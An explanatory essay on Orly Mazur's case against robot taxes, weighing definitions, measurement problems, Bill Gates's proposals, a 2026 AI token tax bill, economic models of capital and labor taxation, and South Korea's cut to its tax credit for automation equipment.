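# Orly Mazur on robot taxes and the alternatives to them

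## What is a robot tax, and what is Mazur's answer to it?

A robot tax, or automation tax, is a tax on businesses that use machines or software in place of human workers. Its supporters hope to slow job losses and replace the tax revenue lost along with wages. Orly Mazur, a professor at Southern Methodist University's Dedman School of Law, thinks the worries behind the idea may be valid but the tax is a mistake. In *Taxing the Robots*, an article in the Pepperdine Law Review, Mazur (2019) called a tax that singles out robots "the wrong tool". She argues that the tax system already taxes income from capital too lightly and income from labor too heavily, and that automation makes this problem worse. She would tax the two alike and add help for workers from outside the tax system.

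Mazur writes mostly about taxation and technology, and before teaching she worked on international tax as an accountant at PricewaterhouseCoopers, according to *Orly Mazur*, her page on the SMU Dedman School of Law website. She has returned to robots several times since 2019. In November 2022 she gave a Tax Notes podcast interview, *I, Taxpayer*, a week after Ryan Abbott, a law professor at the University of Surrey, made the case for robot taxes on the same program. In a 2024 book chapter, *The Taxation of Robots and Its Global Challenges*, she examined the proposals from an international perspective and again concluded that a robot tax is not the best solution. Her school lists another chapter, "Policy Options to Address the 'Robot Threat'", as forthcoming in 2026 in a volume on the taxation of data and artificial intelligence. In January 2026 she also discussed the subject on Cross Border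 Tax Radio's *Taxation of Robots*, including how a country should tax profits that a foreign business earns there through robots with a purely digital presence.

### The tax terms in the dispute

Labor income is pay for work, such as wages and salaries. Capital income comes from owning things, and includes profits, dividends, interest and gains on assets. When a company replaces a clerk with a program, part of the money it used to pay the clerk goes to whoever sold the program, and part may stay with the company's owners as profit. Some labor income has then become capital income.

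The United States taxes wages in two ways. Workers pay income tax on them, and the payroll tax, which funds Social Security and Medicare (the federal programs for pensions and for older people's health care), takes a further share, half from the worker and half from the employer. Capital income bears no payroll tax. High earners do pay a 3.8 percent surtax on their investment income, as Hung, in *Taxation on Automation*, points out. (Annette Hung, an accounting student, made this poster as a summary of the August 2018 draft of Mazur's article.)

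The last term is depreciation. A business pays tax on its profit, so it deducts its costs. It deducts wages as it pays them, but under depreciation it deducts the cost of a machine over the years the machine lasts. Accelerated depreciation moves more of the deduction to the early years, and expensing moves all of it to the first year.

*Should Robots Pay Taxes?* (Abbott and Bogenschneider, 2018) compares a robot that costs $100,000 and lasts seven years with an employee who earns $100,000 in total over the same period. With accelerated depreciation, the firm might deduct $50,000 for the robot in the first year, $30,000 in the second, $10,000 in the third and the rest by the seventh. For the employee, it deducts about $14,300 each year. At the 21 percent corporate rate that began in 2018, the first year's deduction cuts the firm's tax bill by $10,500 for the robot and about $3,000 for the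 employee. Over seven years the firm saves $21,000 in either case, but it gets the savings sooner with the robot.

However, the firm pays for the robot upfront and for the employee over time. Abbott and Bogenschneider answer that many large corporations hold cash that earns little, so they lose less by spending it early than they gain from the early deduction. For a firm that has to borrow, the result depends on the cost of the loan.

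### The three worries

Mazur told Tax Notes that three fears drive the calls for a robot tax. People fear mass unemployment, now that machines have moved from assembly lines and grocery checkouts to the work of lawyers, doctors and journalists. They also fear greater inequality and a loss of government revenue just as displaced workers need more support.

On jobs, Mazur cited two forecasts that were already well known in 2022. One was that automation could take over up to 30 percent of the hours worked worldwide by 2030. The other came from a study by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, and in the interview Mazur described its figure of 47 percent as the share of US jobs that robots will displace. Abbott and Bogenschneider report a weaker finding from the study, that 47 percent of American jobs are at high risk, and a job can be at risk for decades without being displaced.

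The forecasts also measure different things. In 2017 the McKinsey Global Institute, a consulting firm's research arm, estimated that existing technology could automate about half of all work activities but fully automate fewer than five percent of occupations. Both estimates can be true because most jobs include some tasks that a machine can do and others that it can't.

Mazur also cited evidence against the alarming numbers. She said that the most automated countries have mostly had low unemployment and that employment has grown in nearly all occupations despite automation. The first point is weaker than it looks, because firms may automate most where workers are already scarce. According to Hung's summary, her 2018 draft also included evidence on both sides. It cited McKinsey's forecast that automation would displace up to a third of the American workforce by 2030, along with McKinsey's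 expectation that new work would offset the loss. It also cited a World Economic Forum calculation that labor market disruption could lead to a net loss of 5.1 million jobs between 2015 and 2020.

All of these forecasts predate the AI systems that the 2026 proposals target, and the period covered by the World Economic Forum's forecast ended in 2020. Meanwhile, the public has become more pessimistic about jobs. Pringle (2026), in *Bill Gates wants to tax robots to deter businesses from replacing humans*, reports an August 2026 Pew survey in which 71 percent of US adults expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64 percent in 2024. Only 5 percent expected more jobs. The survey measures opinion and doesn't show how many jobs AI has removed.

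Mazur's conclusion doesn't depend on any of the forecasts being right. She told Tax Notes that no one can say with certainty what will happen, but everyone agrees that robots will disrupt the labor market significantly in the short term, and she bases her case on that. She added that the right mix of policies depends partly on how much disruption robots actually cause. The size of the job losses therefore affects how much governments should do, but not her reasons for rejecting a robot tax. Her position is harder to defend if the job losses turn out to be permanent, because part of her answer is to train people for the new jobs that automation creates, and that only works if the jobs exist.

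Automation could widen inequality in more than one way. Machines may displace mainly lower-skilled workers while raising demand for highly skilled ones. Workers in routine jobs may keep their jobs but earn lower wages. Or the gains may go entirely to the owners of the robots, who are a smaller group than skilled workers, according to Hung's summary.

Abbott and Bogenschneider cite Internal Revenue Service figures for 2015, when individual income taxes brought in 49.8 percent of net federal tax collections, employment taxes 35.2 percent and business income taxes 11.7 percent. Investors also pay individual income tax, so the first two figures do not add up to labor's share. For a rough estimate of the revenue that automation could eliminate, they start with the half of work activities that McKinsey considers automatable, which accounts for $2.7 trillion a year in US wages. Workers pay between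 25 and 55 percent in taxes of all kinds, so the loss would be between about $675 billion and $1.5 trillion a year. This is closer to a ceiling than a forecast, because it assumes that firms automate everything they could and that the displaced workers earn nothing elsewhere, and it leaves out any tax on the extra profits.

### What a robot tax would charge

A machine isn't paid a salary, so anyone who wants to tax it has to decide what to base the tax on. Mazur described several options in the interview.

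The most intuitive form of robot tax is a tax on an imputed salary. The government estimates what a human would have earned for the machine's work and charges the owner income or payroll tax on that amount. According to Hung's poster, a San Francisco politician proposed a version for the city in which companies would pay payroll tax on each machine based on the payroll tax it had replaced.

Another approach compares a company's sales with its number of employees instead of looking at individual machines. A firm with $50 million in sales and 100 employees has sales of $500,000 per employee. If it lays off half its staff and sells as much as before, the ratio doubles to $1 million and the tax rises. William Meisel, whose proposal Abbott and Bogenschneider quote, wanted the tax rate to rise with the ratio. He preferred to tax sales rather than profits because companies can manipulate profits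 more easily.

The most extreme suggestion is to treat the robot itself as a taxable person that pays income and payroll taxes. Since a robot has no money of its own, the owner would presumably still pay. The 2018 draft also listed the income a business generates by using automation as a possible tax base.

Mazur said in 2022 that hardly any country had tried such a tax, with South Korea as a small exception. Korean businesses could deduct three to seven percent of their investment in automation equipment from their corporate tax, and in August 2017 the government announced that it would lower that rate by up to two percent. The press called this subsidy cut the world's first robot tax, but Mazur's draft did not count it as one in the strict sense.

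### Bill Gates in 2017 and 2026

The best-known advocate of taxing robots is Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft. In February 2017, the day after the European Parliament rejected a robot tax for fear of stifling innovation, Gates proposed what was in effect an imputed salary for robots. A factory worker who does $50,000 worth of work pays tax on that income, and Gates thought a robot doing the same work should be taxed "at a similar level", as Morris (2017) reported in *Bill Gates Says Robots Should Be Taxed Like Workers*. According to Quartz's *The robot that takes your job should pay taxes, says Bill Gates*, he wanted the tax to slow automation at least temporarily and to pay for other kinds of employment.

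Economists objected at once. Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, called the idea "protectionism against progress". Robert Seamans of New York University warned that where robots complement workers, a tax on robots would also reduce hiring and slow wage growth.

Gates returned to the subject in an August 2026 essay, this time starting with the tax code. He wrote that an employer who hires someone pays payroll tax, while an employer who buys a robot can usually write off the cost right away. Pringle reports that Gates now wants to tax AI tokens as well as robots. TechSpot explains that tokens are the units of text and data that many AI models process, so a token tax would make it more expensive to use AI in place of workers. Gates replied to his critics that they overlook the value of work to individuals and society, and that a richer economy could afford "a little inefficiency as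 the price for keeping people employed".

Gates gave a somewhat different version to Ezra Klein of The New York Times. According to The News International's *Bill Gates has a plan for AI taking human jobs* (2026), he said governments could define a unit of labor and treat it similarly whether a person or a machine supplies it, so that a company that automates pays an equivalent payroll tax. TechSpot's *Bill Gates says robots should pay FICA taxes* (2026) describes the same proposal, using the name of the payroll tax law, FICA.

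An equivalent payroll tax would require someone to judge how much human labor a machine's output represents. A token tax would only require counting tokens, but the rate per token would be the same whether the model is replacing a paralegal or helping a doctor. Gates wants to spare uses that make medicine and education cheaper, so an official would still have to judge which tokens to tax.

### Abbott and Bogenschneider's five options

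Abbott and his co-author Bret Bogenschneider want a tax system that is at least neutral between robots and people. They suggest some combination of five measures.

| Option | How it would work | A complication they note |
|---|---|---|
| Disallow deductions for automation | A firm loses part of its depreciation once its reported level of automation passes a threshold, and states stop exempting the machines from sales tax | It does not make up for the shrinking wage base that funds social insurance |
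| Automation tax | The Treasury charges firms for layoffs that it attributes to automation, much as unemployment insurance costs more for firms that lay off more people | Firms might rush layoffs before the law takes effect, so it would have to measure employment from an earlier date |
| Tax breaks for human workers | Employers stop paying their half of the payroll tax and deduct future wages early | Social Security becomes insolvent sooner unless other revenue fills the gap |
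| Corporate self-employment tax | A firm with unusually high profits relative to its wage bill pays a substitute for the payroll tax it avoids | Meisel's sales ratio would punish discount retailers, which sell a lot at thin margins, so they use profits |
| Higher corporate tax rate | All companies pay more, which shifts the burden from labor toward capital | Accelerated deductions become worth more, so this has to accompany the other measures |

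Only the automation tax and the corporate self-employment tax are robot taxes in the sense that Mazur rejects. A higher corporate rate falls on every company, whether or not it automates. In the interview, Mazur herself suggested relieving employers of their half of the payroll tax as one possible reform. Although Tax Notes booked her and Abbott as opponents, they agree on a good deal, and both object that the tax system burdens labor more than capital. They disagree about whether the remedy should include a special tax on automation.

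## Why does Mazur think a tax on robots would fail?

Mazur told Tax Notes in 2022 that governments would struggle to define a robot and to measure the income it generates. Even if they could do both, she expects the tax would hold back useful technology, push businesses abroad and encourage tax avoidance. She had already warned of the harm to innovation in her 2019 article.

### What counts as a robot?

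A legislature has to define robots before it can tax them. Mazur asked whether a robot is any machine that replaces a human job, whether it has to be physical, and whether algorithms and bots (programs that perform tasks online) count. If the law covers only physical machines, a bakery pays tax on a mechanical arm while a call center that replaces its whole staff with a voice program pays none. If the law also covers software, it's hard to see why a spreadsheet should be exempt, since it does sums that clerks used to do.

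Engineers do have a definition of a factory robot. Brookings' *Tax not the robots* quotes the international standard, which describes a "reprogrammable, multipurpose manipulator" that runs under automatic control and moves along at least three axes. That definition fits a robotic arm well enough, but it excludes a machine built for a single task. A manufacturer could therefore avoid a tax based on it by buying three single-task machines instead of one multipurpose robot.

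Counting robots is a problem too. Douglas Holtz-Eakin, president of the think tank American Action Forum, asked "What counts as one robot?" in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026). A warehouse where one program steers 200 carts might be counted as having one robot or 200.

Mazur also doubts that there is a good reason to tax income from robots differently from income from other capital assets, since many of those displace people too. Robert Atkinson, another opponent of robot taxes, made a similar argument, saying that governments didn't tax tractors for being more efficient than horses. Bogenschneider (2020), in *Will Robots Agree to Pay Taxes?*, calls it a mistake to think that governments left tractors and computers untaxed. But a general sales or property tax on tractors also applies to plows and barns, while Mazur objects to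 a tax on only one kind of equipment.

Supporters have a better reply: tax something other than the robot. Bogenschneider counted at least 11 proposed methods by 2020, and several need no definition of a robot. A government could charge firms for layoffs, for example, or collect more from profitable companies that employ few people. Some supporters call for a Pigouvian tax, which charges an activity for the costs it imposes on others, as a carbon tax does. They argue that the harm to displaced workers justifies the tax, whatever kind of machine displaced them. That answers Mazur's question about other assets, but the government would have to measure the displacement.

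### Measuring what a machine earns or replaces

Estimating an imputed salary is simple enough when a welding robot replaces one welder. Mazur told Tax Notes that many cases are harder, because a machine may help a worker, create a new job or do something no human has done.

A program might save each of 40 accountants an hour a week. That adds up to one full-time job, but no accountant has been replaced. The firm may use the time to take on more clients, or it may not replace the next accountant who leaves. The imputed salary could be anything from zero to a full accountant's pay, depending on what the firm decides later. The estimate also gets less reliable with time, because once machines have done a job for 20 years, there is no human wage to base it on.

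The ratio of sales to employees avoids these estimates, because firms already report both numbers. However, it measures how few people a firm employs, and automation is only one reason for employing few. Take an automated factory and a trading firm with no robots, each with sales of $50 million:

| | Automated factory | Trading firm |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | $50 million | $50 million |
| Employees | 100 | 10 |
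| Sales per employee | $500,000 | $5 million |
| Wages paid | $6 million | $1.5 million |
| Profit | $6 million | $500,000 |
| Profit per dollar of wages | $1.00 | $0.33 |

The trading firm's sales per employee are ten times higher because it buys and resells expensive goods, which takes few people. A tax that rises with this ratio would therefore tax it most heavily, even though it has automated nothing.

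Under Abbott and Bogenschneider's version, which compares profits with the wage bill, the factory correctly pays more. But this version would fail for an investment fund with ten well-paid employees and $20 million in profit, because the fund would pay more than the factory whether or not it used any robots.

Another fix would be to tax only increases in a firm's ratio. A factory that replaced half its staff would then pay the tax, and the trading firm wouldn't. But a company automated from the start would also avoid it, while one that outsourced its cleaning would owe it without having bought a machine.

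A tax on layoffs would at least be based on a count of actual people. Bogenschneider rates such a tax, modeled on unemployment insurance, as neutral between robots and workers, hard to avoid, and able to raise moderate revenue. He rates it poor on incentives, by which he means the tax deductions that attract investment in robots. His ratings are preliminary judgments, not the results of a study. The tax would also miss a job lost when a firm doesn't replace an accountant who leaves, and officials would have to decide whether a machine or a bad year caused each layoff.

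### The cost to innovation

A tax on robots makes them more expensive, so companies buy fewer of them and have less reason to develop better ones. Mazur thinks robots raise productivity and create jobs, and that a tax would therefore worsen the problems it was meant to solve. She told Tax Notes that it is "never a good idea to penalize technological progress." Brookings also gives a reason to worry about too little automation, since firms that adopt robots tend to perform better but many haven't adopted them, perhaps because they lack information, capital or skilled staff.

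The argument assumes that the robots a tax deters would have been worth having. Bogenschneider disputes this, arguing that efficiency depends on the cost of each unit of output and that human labor is sometimes cheaper than automation. Taxes are part of that cost, so comparing the efficiency of a robot and a worker requires looking at how the government taxes each. Mazur partly agrees, because she thinks the payroll tax may lead employers to automate when it isn't economically efficient. A tax that stopped only those robot purchases wouldn't harm productivity, but a tax on every robot would also deter efficient ones.

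Economists have also tried to calculate how large a robot tax should be. Costinot and Werning, in *Robots, Trade, and Luddism*, start from the fact that governments can't compensate each person who loses from a new technology. If they could, they would let firms use the most productive machines and pay the losers directly. In practice, they mostly redistribute through income tax, which discourages some people from working. The government in their model therefore has two tools: a tax on labor income, with rates that vary with earnings, and a flat-rate tax on the firms that the new technology affects.

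In such a model, a robot tax reduces output somewhat, but it can also narrow the wage gap before income tax applies, so less redistribution is needed through the income tax. The best rate balances the two effects. Costinot and Werning estimate it with formulas that depend on a few measurable quantities, called sufficient statistics, rather than by modeling every part of the economy. These quantities include the measured effects of robots on people at different income levels.

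According to MIT's *Should we tax robots?*, the best tax is low, between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, given current US income taxes. That is $1,000 to $3,700 for a $100,000 robot. Werning said that the model had all the ingredients for a big tax and that the researchers hadn't known what they would find. Gates's original proposal would cost much more. If the same robot did $50,000 worth of work a year, payroll tax at roughly 15 percent would be about $7,500 every year.

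In Costinot and Werning's model, the best tax may get smaller as automation deepens and inequality grows. The formulas depend on how robots affect the distribution of wages, so greater inequality doesn't automatically call for a higher rate. They also find that technological progress is always welcome, even when the government has only these limited tools to deal with its effects.

These results count against Mazur's claim that it is never a good idea to penalize technology, since a small tax can do more good than harm. But they also strengthen her practical objections. In the model, the government can tell which firms to tax. A tax of at most 3.7 percent, the highest best rate, would probably bring only a small benefit, and the cost of defining robots, auditing firms and settling disputes could cancel it out. The rates also apply to robots, not to today's language models. Costinot and Werning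 had released a version of the paper by September 2018.

### Relocation, double taxation and avoidance

A country that taxes robots competes with countries that don't, some of which may subsidize robots. Mazur expects businesses to move their investment, and jobs with it, to the cheaper country. The lost jobs could include those of people who work alongside robots, whom the tax was never meant to affect.

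Bogenschneider replied that this argument rests on the doctrine that capital always migrates away from taxes, while "nearly all the empirical evidence" suggests that it migrates toward higher-tax countries. He explains this through tax deductions. Suppose a profitable company can build an automated factory in South Korea or Panama. A $10 million deduction for the equipment saves the company $2.5 million in a country with a 25 percent tax rate, but nothing in a country with no tax. Once the factory is running, the company can move much of the profit out of the high-tax country through transfer pricing (setting the prices at which its subsidiaries trade with one another).

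Bogenschneider's evidence is weak, though. He cites an OECD database of tax rates and notes that developed countries with a lot of capital tend to have high taxes. But those countries also have skilled workers, good infrastructure and rich customers, so the comparison doesn't show what happens to investment when one of them raises its taxes.

The argument also fits some taxes much better than others. A higher corporate rate makes deductions more valuable, so it might attract investment as he describes. A fee for each robot or a tax on its imputed salary has no such effect. Taking away the deductions, the first of the five options he and Abbott proposed, would remove the incentive his reply depends on. And if companies shift their profits abroad anyway, the country keeps the factory but loses much of the revenue, one of the losses that worries Mazur.

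Relocation is probably a smaller danger for some robots than for others. A restaurant can't send its kitchen robot abroad and still serve its customers. Software is much easier to move. An insurer could run its claims program on a foreign server without its staff or customers noticing. Mazur pointed out that a robot tax generally applies where the robot is, so the owner of a program can avoid the tax by moving it. It may not even be clear which country a cloud program is in.

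Countries that define robots differently could also tax the same program twice or not at all. Suppose the insurer is in one country and the server is in another. If the first country treats the program as a robot and taxes the insurer, while the second treats the server as a robot and taxes its operator, both tax the same work. If the first counts only physical machines and the second counts only software used by its own residents, neither collects anything. Mazur thinks countries would have to agree on a definition to prevent this, which she expects to be extremely difficult.

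Mazur also worried that a complicated tax would be hard for even honest firms to comply with and hard for the authorities to check, and that robots might invent tax avoidance strategies no person has thought of. Bogenschneider goes further on avoidance and expects advanced AI to become at least as good as people at arranging a company's affairs to reduce its taxes. He nevertheless predicts that AI systems will choose to pay income tax at high rates, to encourage investment. He bases this prediction on an association between high tax rates and economic growth in human societies, not on the behavior of any AI system.

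### The 2026 token tax bill

In August 2026, House Democrats Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), which would tax the use of AI tokens without defining a robot. The bill would also set up a Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor to create jobs. Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, classifies a robot tax as falling on employers and a token tax as falling on AI companies and the businesses that use their products.

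Under the bill, a company's tax is the higher of two amounts. Osmonbekov (2026), in *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*, gives these as 2 percent of the value of the company's tokens and 3 percent of its revenue from AI services and certain transactions with affiliates. These rates apply when unemployment is 5 percent or less, and they rise with unemployment.

A company with $10 billion in AI revenue would therefore owe $300 million under the revenue calculation. The token calculation would produce a higher tax only if the company's tokens were worth over $15 billion. For a company that charges customers roughly what its tokens are worth, the tax is in effect a tax on revenue.

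A tax on value makes the definition problem smaller because it depends less on the number of tokens than a fixed charge per token would. The bill defines tokens as discrete units of data, according to Leddy in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. Holtz-Eakin has asked how anyone would identify one. Deciding which revenue comes from AI is harder. If a search engine shows an AI answer above its advertisements, someone has to decide how much of the advertising income to attribute to the answer.

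A token tax also deals better with relocation. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, argue for charging it at the point of sale, so that a country taxes AI where people use it rather than where the servers are. Moving the insurer's claims program abroad would then not change the tax, provided the country could collect from a foreign seller. Taxes on data centers don't have this advantage. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation has warned that ending deductions for American data centers could drive that investment overseas.

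A company that runs an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers might not buy tokens from anyone. The bill would tax the company for deploying such a model, but only if it uses the model "to reduce workforce costs", according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). That condition raises the question Mazur asked about job-displacing and job-enhancing robots. If a hospital uses an open-weight model to draft its doctors' notes and a year later doesn't replace two clerks who retire, whether it owes the tax depends on why it didn't replace them.

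For everyone else, the bill doesn't distinguish AI that replaces workers from AI that helps them. Linking the tax rate to unemployment partly makes up for this, because it lets the government respond to job losses across the economy without tracing each one to a machine. But unemployment also rises in ordinary recessions, so the tax on AI that helps workers would rise then too.

In *Future tax policy*, Korinek and Lee Lockwood argue that it is more important for AI taxes to distinguish between services that people consume and investments that businesses use to produce other things. A tax on a chatbot subscription for personal use is like a sales tax, while a tax on AI that a factory uses to design parts raises the cost of whatever the factory makes. A token tax that falls on both at the same rate has the problem that Mazur sees in robot taxes, because it makes one tool of production more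 expensive and leaves others alone. A firm that replaces a clerk with conventional software or a mechanical sorter would pay no token tax.

Casar's office says the tax would save jobs by helping to offset the tax break for automation, but at the starting rates the effect would be slight. Suppose a company could replace a clerk who earns $50,000 with AI services that cost $20,000 a year. If the AI company passed on the whole 3 percent tax, the customer would pay $600 more, but it would save about $3,750 by no longer paying the employer's half of the clerk's payroll tax. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, has said his company would be willing to pay a 10 percent token tax, but even that would add only $2,000. Under either tax, the company would probably still replace the clerk, because it would save about $30,000 before taxes.

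A much higher rate might save the job, but then the company wouldn't buy the AI services and the government would collect no tax on them. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon describe this conflict in the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. A tax that raises a lot of money probably does little to slow AI down, because a tax that greatly reduces AI use shrinks its own base. At 2 or 3 percent, the bill is better suited to paying for new jobs than to protecting existing ones.

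## Does the tax system favor machines over workers?

Mazur's alternative to a robot tax rests on her claim that existing law undertaxes capital income and overtaxes labor income, and that this leads companies to buy robots they wouldn't otherwise want. There is good evidence that the two are taxed differently, but it's less clear that the difference causes much automation.

Soled and Thomas, in *Automation and the Income Tax*, trace the lighter treatment of capital back to 1921, when Congress cut the tax on capital gains (profits from selling assets) to 12.5 percent, while the top rate on ordinary income was 58 percent. Capital gains have had a lower rate ever since, except for four years after the 1986 tax reform. Like Mazur, Soled and Thomas want all income to be taxed similarly.

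But a company choosing between a clerk and a program has little reason to consider its shareholders' capital gains. It compares their costs after its own taxes, and those costs depend mainly on the payroll tax and the deduction for equipment.

### Two worked examples

An employer pays payroll tax of 7.65 percent on top of most wages, so a worker who earns $50,000 a year costs $53,825. If a machine can do the same job for $52,000 a year, the company saves $1,825 by choosing the machine, even though it costs $2,000 more than the worker's wage. This is the over-automation that Mazur described to Tax Notes. In this example, the tax changes the company's decision only if the machine costs between $50,000 and $53,825 a year.

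Expensing benefits a company by letting it save tax sooner. If a company with a 21 percent tax rate buys a machine for $100,000 and expenses it, deducting the full price immediately, it saves $21,000 in tax at once. If it has to deduct $20,000 at the end of each of the next five years, it saves $4,200 each time. Discounted at 8 percent a year, those savings are worth about $16,800 today. Expensing is therefore worth about $4,200 more to the company, or 4 percent of the machine's price. The gain is usually smaller because companies can use accelerated depreciation even without expensing.

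### How much automation do taxes cause?

In *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), economists at MIT and Boston University, try to measure the whole difference between the taxes on labor and capital. For labor, they combine both halves of the payroll tax, 15.3 percent, with an average income tax of about 10 percent for people outside the top 5 percent of earners. They also adjust for benefits such as health insurance, which workers value at less than the employer spends on them. This gives an effective tax of 25.5 percent, or 33.5 percent counting the public benefits that people lose when they find work.

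One way to measure the tax rate on capital is to compare what an investment earns for the company with what investors keep after corporate and personal taxes. By this measure, the tax rate on equipment and software fell from about 20 percent in 2000 to 10 percent in the 2010s, and to 5 percent after the 2017 tax law. More generous depreciation allowances account for about half of the decline.

The economists then put these rates into a model in which firms divide production into tasks and assign each task to a machine or a person, whichever is cheaper after tax. The tasks that matter most are those where the machine and the worker cost nearly the same, because automating one displaces a worker but saves the firm almost nothing. The $52,000 machine is an example, since it cuts the cost of the job by only 3.4 percent.

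In the model, the best tax rates are about 18 percent on labor and 27 percent on capital. Moving to them from the rates of the 2010s would shrink the range of automated tasks by 4.1 percent and raise employment by 4.02 percent. Welfare would rise much less, by the equivalent of 0.38 percent more consumption.

This is the strongest numerical support for Mazur's position. Acemoglu and colleagues agree with her that if the government sets the taxes on labor and capital correctly, it has no reason to tax automation separately. But if it can't change the existing rates, they, unlike Mazur, recommend an automation tax of about 10 percent, so that firms would automate a task only if the machine cut its cost by more than that. Employment would then rise by 1.14 percent. Costinot and Werning calculated a much lower tax of 1 to 3.7 percent, but theirs is meant to reduce inequality, while this one is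 meant to raise employment.

Their results depend on how strongly people respond to taxes. They assume that when investors keep 1 percent more of their returns, the supply of capital rises by 0.65 percent. Their evidence comes largely from wealth taxes in small economies such as Denmark and the Netherlands. Many theoretical models assume a much stronger response, and if those models are right, a 27 percent tax on capital would be too high.

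Garrett Watson of the Tax Foundation, a think tank, doubts that the gap between taxes on labor and capital is so wide. In *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, he cites Gabriel Zucman and Emmanuel Saez, who found that labor taxes were only slightly higher in 2018. But their estimate covers all capital, while Acemoglu and his co-authors looked at equipment and software, which are taxed less than buildings. A company that replaces workers mostly buys equipment and software, so the narrower estimate is more relevant here.

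### Hemel's objections

Daniel Hemel, a law professor, named Mazur among the scholars whose argument he considers misguided. He objects in *Does the Tax Code Favor Robots?* that a robot is not simply capital, because people design, program and build it, and they pay tax on what they earn. In his example, a bar replaces its bartenders with robots. Metal and plastic probably account for little of the robots' price, so the bar is in effect replacing its bartenders with engineers in a distant office.

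This changes the payroll tax example. Suppose the whole $52,000 goes to employing the people who make and maintain the machine, including the 7.65 percent payroll tax their employers pay on their wages. Without that tax, the machine would cost about $48,300 and the worker $50,000. The machine is cheaper with or without the payroll tax, which raises the cost of both.

Part of a machine's price is profit, and some of the work may take place abroad, where employers don't pay US payroll tax. In this example, the payroll tax changes the company's decision if wages subject to that tax make up less than about 54 percent of the machine's price.

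The engineers' salaries matter too, because the Social Security part of the payroll tax applies only to pay up to a ceiling, which was $132,900 in 2019. An employer therefore paid payroll tax of only about 4.2 percent on a $300,000 engineer's salary that year. If engineers earning that much did all the work on the machine, it would cost about $49,900 before payroll tax, only $100 less than the worker. Hemel's objection weakens Mazur's argument a good deal, but how much depends on who makes the machine.

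Hemel also doubts that the payroll tax makes workers more expensive. The standard view among economists is that workers bear both halves of the tax, because employers offset their half by paying lower wages. If so, the worker in the example would earn $53,825 without the employer's half, and the $52,000 machine would still be cheaper. This argument doesn't work for people on the minimum wage, because their employers can't legally pay them less. Hemel accepts that the standard view could be wrong, but thinks anyone who blames the payroll tax for automation has to explain why it is.

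He then turns to Abbott and Bogenschneider's comparison of a $100,000 robot with an employee who earns the same total over seven years. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the company could cover those wages by setting aside about $69,500 now, so the fair comparison is with a robot at that price. The company could put the $69,500 into another investment that it can expense, which would give it the same deduction as the robot. As it withdrew money to pay the employee, the wage deduction would cancel the tax on the withdrawals.

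The same reasoning applies to the $100,000 machine in the second example. At 8 percent, paying a worker about $25,000 at the end of each year for five years also costs $100,000 in today's money.

| | Cost today | Value today of the tax deductions |
|---|---|---|
| Machine, deducted evenly over five years | $100,000 | $16,800 |
| Machine, expensed | $100,000 | $21,000 |
| Worker, with wages deducted as the company pays them | $100,000 | $21,000 |

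Here, expensing removes the machine's disadvantage of about $4,200 without giving it an advantage over the worker. Watson likewise writes that companies can already deduct labor costs as they incur them, so expensing treats labor and capital alike.

With expensing, a company in effect pays no tax on an investment that only just breaks even. If it borrows to buy the machine, it can also deduct the interest, and the tax can become a subsidy. Hemel replies that the interest deduction doesn't matter if the lender pays tax on the interest, but he notes that foreign and tax-exempt investors hold much of America's corporate debt. Acemoglu and colleagues estimate that corporate bondholders pay an average of about 17 percent on their interest, less than the 21 percent the company saves by deducting it. Companies usually pay wages as the work is done, so they have less need to borrow for a worker than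 for a machine.

Hemel's broadest objection is to the claim that the law undertaxes capital. Suppose someone earns $10 and saves it for a year at 10 percent interest. If the government taxes all income at 40 percent, the saver ends up with $6.36 to spend. If it lowers the rate on interest to 20 percent, the saver has $6.48. If it taxes only spending, at 40 percent, the saver has $6.60. American law is closest to the middle case, which taxes savers less than a full income tax would but more than a tax on spending would. To call capital undertaxed, Mazur needs a reason to prefer the income tax to the spending tax, and the arrival of robots isn't one.

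Hemel also doesn't expect automation to reduce tax revenue. Engineers generally pay higher tax rates than bartenders, so revenue may rise when pay shifts from bartenders to engineers. But he makes an exception for founders, who receive much of their earnings from work as shares. They pay capital gains tax when they sell the shares. If they keep the shares until they die, their heirs can sell them without paying tax on the gains from the founders' lifetimes.

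Mazur's premise holds up best when automation turns wages into gains on shares, because the government may then collect much less than it did from the workers. It is also partly right when a company borrows to buy its machines or imports them. But expensing doesn't by itself favor machines over workers, and Mazur's claim that the tax system causes companies to automate too much is weaker than her claim that it taxes owners lightly.

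### Removing the incentives to automate

Mazur wrote, in a passage of her article that Hemel quotes, that tax incentives for buying capital assets probably lead to "an overinvestment in automation". A government could withdraw these incentives instead of adding a tax. That would be compatible with her objection to robot taxes as long as the government withdrew them for all equipment.

The best test so far is South Korea's cut to its tax credit for automation equipment, which took effect in 2018 for medium-sized and large companies but not for small ones. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues (2025), in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax*, studied the effects with data on robot installations by industry and on individual firms. Korean industries installed 28 percent fewer robots relative to the same industries in Japan, according to ITIF's *Industries Impacted by Quasi Robot Tax South Korea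 Reduced Industrial Robot Installations* (2026). (ITIF is an American think tank that opposes robot taxes.)

Companies with enough money moved some of their spending from robots to hiring, and the quality of their investments improved. Holtmann and colleagues take this as a sign that the credit had led companies to overinvest in automation. Companies short of money just invested less. The effect on jobs is less certain. The researchers report that affected firms increased employment, but ITIF describes the average effect as statistically insignificant.

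The 28 percent fall in robot installations is surprisingly large for such a small cut in the tax credit. *Essays on the real Effects of Taxation* (Braun, 2026) puts the cut at 2 percent, while ITIF reports that the credit for large firms fell from 7 to 3 percent, so a $100,000 robot became $2,000 to $4,000 more expensive. Companies would have to be extremely sensitive to price for that alone to explain the fall. They knew about the cut in advance, so some may have bought their robots early.

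Unlike expensing, a tax credit refunds part of the machine's price on top of the usual deductions, which makes the machine cheaper relative to a worker even by Hemel's reasoning. The Korean study supports Mazur's warning about overinvestment, but only for subsidies of this kind.

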